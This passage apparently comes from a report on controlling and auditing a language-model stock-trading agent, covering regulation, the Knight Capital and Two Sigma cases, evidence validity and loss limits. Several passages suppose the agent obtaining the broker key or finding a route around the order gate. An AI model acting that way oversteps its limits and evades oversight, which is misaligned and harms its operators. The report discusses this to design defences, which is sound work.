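Audits of the companies that build AI models are still at an early stage. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes that outside experts verify what leading developers claim about safety and security, and compare those developers' systems and practices with relevant standards. The auditors would need secure access to information that the companies don't publish. The proposal defines four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditors.

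These levels could also describe audits of a trading agent. A two-week review of the gate's code belongs near the bottom. An audit would come closer to the top if it combined attestation of every order, a key store that the operators can't change alone, and regular comparison with the broker's list.

On 29 September 2026, US President Donald Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on advanced AI. According to the Associated Press, it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. If a company chose its own auditor under the accord, it would create the conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment removed.

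Audits of this kind could help the operators check the model provider, one of the six connections that the example agent needs. The operators can't observe from outside whether the provider's servers can browse the web or run code for the agent, but an auditor with access to the provider's systems could check. The auditor could also examine how the provider tests its models and protects them from theft.

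However, the order gate, the broker key and the firewall belong to the trading firm, so an audit of the model's developer would not normally include them. A developer could pass at the highest level while one of its customers runs a gate whose counter resets at every restart. Trading rules require some checks, but the firm carries out and certifies many of these itself. Beyond those checks, an outsider will examine the gate only if the operators, their broker or their customers arrange it.

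## What trading rules require, and what happens when the system changes

In the US, a broker has to check orders itself, even if its customers have built their own gate. Rule 15c3-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, applies to brokers and dealers with market access, meaning those that can send orders to an exchange or let customers do so. The example agent's orders therefore pass through both its operators' gate and the broker's, but the rule covers only the broker's.

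### What firms must check

As set out in the *Code of Federal Regulations*, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker needs pre-trade controls, which check an order before it reaches the market. They must be reasonably designed to

- reject orders that would exceed credit or capital limits, which the broker sets in advance for each customer and for itself,
- reject orders that exceed appropriate price or size limits, or that look like duplicates,
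- stop customers from trading securities that are off limits to them, and
- keep everyone except approved people and accounts out of the trading systems.

The broker doesn't have to know or enforce the example agent's restrictions. Suppose the agent obtained the broker key and ordered 5,000 shares. The broker would have to reject the order only if it exceeded the broker's limits. For many customers, 5,000 shares of a large company is an ordinary order.

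The controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which adopted the rule, allows only limited exceptions. A broker may hand certain regulatory controls to a customer that is also a registered broker, but the first broker remains responsible for them. According to the National Law Review, SEC staff also let brokers use other companies' risk software if they keep exclusive control of it and don't rely only on the vendor's assurances. An ordinary customer's order gate therefore can't replace the broker's controls, even if the customer has proved the gate correct.

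At least once a year, the broker must review how well the controls work. Its chief executive must certify that the review took place and that the controls comply with the rule.

This certificate is a much weaker claim than the one the operators want to verify, which is that no input in any state leads to a forbidden effect. Because the rule requires reasonable design, a broker can comply and still let a bad order through, or break the rule even when nothing goes wrong.

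The EU's counterpart is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6. It applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm, which would not normally include a private customer with a trading agent. Each year, such a firm must assess its own trading systems. Its risk management staff write a validation report, internal auditors examine it if the firm has any, and senior management approves it. The firm must then correct any deficiencies the report identifies.

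The yearly assessment includes stress tests at twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. If the example agent had used its full allowance of 20 orders in a day, its operators would test it with 40. The test is meant to check that the system can cope with the load. It would also show whether the gate refuses the last 20 orders, but it wouldn't reveal a way to bypass the gate.

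RTS 6 also requires someone designated by senior management to review any material change to the live trading system beforehand, in proportion to the size of the change. The article on changes doesn't expressly require a new test. The UK version of the regulation in the FCA Handbook, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), requires a firm to establish clear methods for development and testing before it deploys or substantially updates an algorithm. How much the firm retests after an update depends largely on the methods it has chosen.

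### Regulators on AI agents

Both rules are binding, and both are older than language-model trading agents. Regulators have mostly responded by explaining how existing rules apply to them.

FINRA, the US brokerage regulator, states in *GenAI*, part of its 2026 oversight report, that its rules are meant to be technologically neutral and still apply when firms use AI. One of them requires a "reasonably designed" supervisory system, nearly the same standard as in Rule 15c3-5. FINRA also suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems, where to require human approval, and how to track and restrict the agent's actions. This is guidance, so a broker that ignored it would not automatically break a rule, but it might find it harder to show that its supervision was reasonable.

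In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) in November. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, the regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible even if another company supplied the AI system. The FCA also wants firms to work out how to recognise a customer's agent and establish what it is allowed to do. A broker that did this could enforce the customer's restrictions as well as its own. Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms* reports that firms must understand how autonomous their systems are and be able to control the risks "in real time and in stress situations". The page is guidance, but the FCA can fine or prosecute firms that break the existing requirements it is based on.

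A month earlier, the FCA had published examples of good and poor practice from its work with firms. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the FCA document explicitly says it creates no new regulatory expectations.

AI agents are already common in British finance, though probably not agents that trade on their own. In a survey the Bank of England and the FCA published in October 2026, 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents. Most of these agents supported decisions that people made and carried out, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). The results describe only the firms that took part.

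### Knight Capital

The best-documented failure under Rule 15c3-5 occurred on 1 August 2012, when the US broker Knight Capital lost control of a non-AI program that sent orders to the market. Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the failure happened.

The program, called SMARS, received large orders and split them into smaller ones. One of its features, Power Peg, counted the shares traded for a large order and stopped sending smaller orders when the large one was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, it moved the counting function to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would send orders without end if anyone switched it on.

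In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders. To activate the code, Knight reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had once activated Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody noticed. Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth read the flag the old way and ran Power Peg. In 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades for more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. The company lost over $460 million.

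The average trade was for about 99 shares, so a limit of 100 shares per order, like the example agent's, would have done little. A limit on the total could have stopped the program within seconds. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions collected, but no automated control enforced it. Staff watched the positions on a screen that didn't display the limits.

Knight also had checks on orders before they reached SMARS, but no adequate ones after they left it. The SEC suggests comparing the orders that leave the router with those that entered it. An operator can make the same mistake by placing the order gate in front of other software that can create orders. If that software resends an order whenever the broker's confirmation is late, it can send the broker ten orders when the gate approved only one.

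Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the trouble started, staff tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so those servers also began to run Power Peg.

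Knight had carried out the checks the rule requires, though badly. In 2011 its compliance staff listed the existing controls, confirmed that they worked as intended, and concluded that they satisfied the rule. The staff didn't consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011, the firm lost nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk used leftover test data. It corrected that fault without looking for similar ones.

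Knight's chief executive signed the yearly certificate in March 2012. The SEC found it defective because it stated that Knight had "processes" to comply, instead of stating that the controls did comply. Better wording would not have prevented the accident, because Knight deployed the new code four months later.

The SEC concluded that Knight's controls had fallen short of the rule since at least July 2011, more than a year before the loss. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of what it had lost in the accident, in what the SEC (2013) announced as its first enforcement action under the rule. The case shows that a firm can complete a yearly review and still overlook the component that sends its orders, although one case can't show how many accidents the rule has prevented.

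### Two Sigma

According to the SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), Jian Wu, a model developer at the New York investment firm Two Sigma, secretly altered at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023. The models predicted how securities would perform. His changes allegedly made them copy the forecasts of other Two Sigma models, while he collected millions of dollars in pay for forecasts the firm believed were new. Two Sigma then traded in amounts and concentrations it hadn't intended, and some clients ended up at least $165 million worse off. Prosecutors have also brought criminal charges against Wu.

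Two Sigma repaid the clients. In January 2025, the SEC (2025) announced that the firm would also pay $90 million in civil penalties, in a settlement covering its failure to reasonably address known vulnerabilities in its models, supervisory failures, and a breach of a whistleblower protection rule.

An order gate would probably have passed these trades, since copied forecasts can lead to ordinary orders. The firm could have looked for the change itself by comparing the hash of each live model and its settings with that of the last approved version every night. An unauthorised change would then show up the next morning. The people who can change the model must not be able to change the list of approved hashes.

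### How long a check stays valid

Every check applies to specific versions of specific components. Knight's tests of Power Peg were no longer valid after Knight moved the counting function in 2005. Its attempt to go back to the old code failed for a similar reason, because that code had worked when the flag still had its old meaning.

Operators can track which verification results still hold by recording, with each one, the version or hash of everything it depends on. If any of these changes, that result is void until someone repeats the check or shows that the change doesn't affect the result.

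| What changes | Evidence that no longer counts | Evidence that still counts |
|---|---|---|
| The language model, its prompt or its strategy files | Clean trading days, and tests of the agent's behaviour | The proof and tests of the gate |
| The gate's code or settings | The proof, review and tests of the gate, and the auditor's hash | The network analysis |
| The compiler or a software library | The match between source code and binary, and tests of the old binary | The proof about the source code, if it assumes nothing about the library |
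| The broker's interface | Tests against the old interface, and any proof that assumes how the broker replies | The review of who can read the broker key |
| The firewall, or a feature of a permitted website | The network analysis | The proof about the gate |
| The broker key, or the logins to the account | The check of who can place orders | The proof about the gate |

The model and its prompt are likely to change most often. These changes don't affect the evidence about the gate, because a proof of the gate covers any order the model might propose. This is a good reason to put as many restrictions as possible into the gate. But after a model change, operators can no longer trust their network just because the old agent never got around the gate, since a more capable agent may find a route that the old one missed.

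Frequent changes also limit what operators can infer from a clean record. The upper bound of 1.2% a day requires a full year of clean trading with the same agent. If the model provider replaces the model every three months, the record restarts after about 63 trading days, and the bound never falls below 3/63, or nearly 5%. An agent that revises its own strategies overnight, as AllPath does, never accumulates more than one clean day, and the exact bound after one day is 95%, too high to be useful.

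This is stricter than common sense, because an agent with one new sentence in its prompt will usually behave much as it did before. The old record is still a reason to expect good behaviour. But the operators can now state the bound only by assuming that the change made no difference, which nothing in the record supports.

RTS 6 requires a review of every "proposed" material change. This is hard to apply when a model provider updates its model without the operators' knowledge, because nobody at the firm proposed the change. Operators should use a fixed model version if the provider offers one. FINRA suggests that firms record which version they used and when, which at least lets them work out later which tests still apply.

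The broker's interface can change in the same way. If the broker added a tool that transfers money, or started to read the quantity field as a dollar amount, the gate's approvals would have a different effect even though its code was the same. The gate could compare the broker's list of tools and interface version with those the operators tested, and block trading if either differs.

The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that some firms had not adapted their monitoring as their systems changed, and that the FCA believes agentic systems need "continuous, conditional assurance". A natural reading of this phrase is that an approval should remain valid only while its conditions are met, which makes a yearly certificate poorly suited to a system that changes every week.

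### Limiting the loss from an unknown loophole

Operators who can't rule out a loophole can still limit what it costs them. The simplest way is to give the agent a separate account with little money in it. If the account holds $10,000, and the agent can only buy shares with this cash and sell shares it already holds, it can lose at most $10,000 by trading in that account, because a share price can't fall below zero. This limit holds even if the gate fails or the agent obtains the broker key. The broker would also reject the $400,000 order that the example gate permits.

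Limits that the broker enforces are useful for the same reason, since an order that bypasses the gate still has to obey them. The limits required by Rule 15c3-5 may be far too high for this purpose, so the operators should set lower ones if the broker lets them, as Coinbase does. These limits should also use a different measure from the gate's. If the gate and the broker both limit the number of shares but not the amount of money, they have the same rule gap.

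A kill switch stops the agent in an emergency. The European Commission's RTS 6 requires a firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every trading venue. That would hardly help with the example agent, because its market orders leave nothing to cancel. Its operators need a switch that prevents new orders, for instance by having the broker cancel the key.

A person or program also has to use the switch in time. Knight's program traded almost 9 million shares a minute while staff looked for the cause. For the example agent, a separate program could check every ten seconds how many orders the broker has accepted that day, and have the key cancelled if there are more than 20. If the agent found a bypass route and sent one order a second, it could then place about ten extra orders before the program detected them, plus any that arrived while the broker cancelled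 the key. The agent machine must have no access to this program. The switch also doesn't close existing positions, so the operators have to decide beforehand who will sell them and when.

### Losses beyond the account balance

The $10,000 limit depends on the agent trading only with its own cash and shares. Suppose the broker offers margin, a loan for buying securities, and the agent borrows another $10,000 to buy $20,000 of shares. If the shares fall by 60%, they are worth $8,000. Selling them repays only part of the loan, so the operators have lost their $10,000 and still owe $2,000. In general, if the position is k times the balance, a fall of more than 1/k costs more than the whole balance. A broker will usually try to sell the shares before this happens, but prices can fall sharply overnight.

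Short selling is worse because the loss has no upper limit. If the agent borrows 100 shares, sells them at $50, and has to buy them back at $200 after a takeover bid, it loses $15,000. On an account that allows short selling, the example gate would let this happen because it permits sell orders of up to 100 shares each without checking whether the account holds them. The agent could sell 2,000 borrowed shares in a day. The operators could have the broker switch off margin and short selling, or add a rule that the agent may sell only shares the account holds. Foster and Sherman expect that brokers may extend agentic trading to options and futures, some of which can also lose more than the customer paid in.

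The balance also doesn't bound the loss if the account refills automatically from the customer's bank, or if the agent can reach another account.

The operators may also owe other people more than the account holds. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by over 10%, and some other traders got worse prices as a result. Many of Knight's orders were also unlawful short sales, because it hadn't marked them as short or arranged to borrow the shares. An agent with $10,000 can't move the market that much, but it could trade on inside information or publish a client's confidential data, and the resulting fines and claims wouldn't depend on the size of its account.

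Insurance covers little of this. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation pays customers of a failed US broker up to $500,000 each if assets are missing. Finder points out that it doesn't cover a fall in an investment's value, so it wouldn't compensate a customer whose agent made a bad or unintended trade at a solvent broker. Robinhood says in its terms that the customer bears that loss and that it doesn't control, supervise or audit the agents customers connect.

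It is unclear whether such terms settle the matter. In their letter to the SEC, Foster, Sherman and five other House members asked whether a customer's use of an outside agent reduces any of the broker's legal duties, and what liability the agent's developer has. The letter has no legal force, and by late August 2026, almost a month after their deadline, Finder knew of no public reply.
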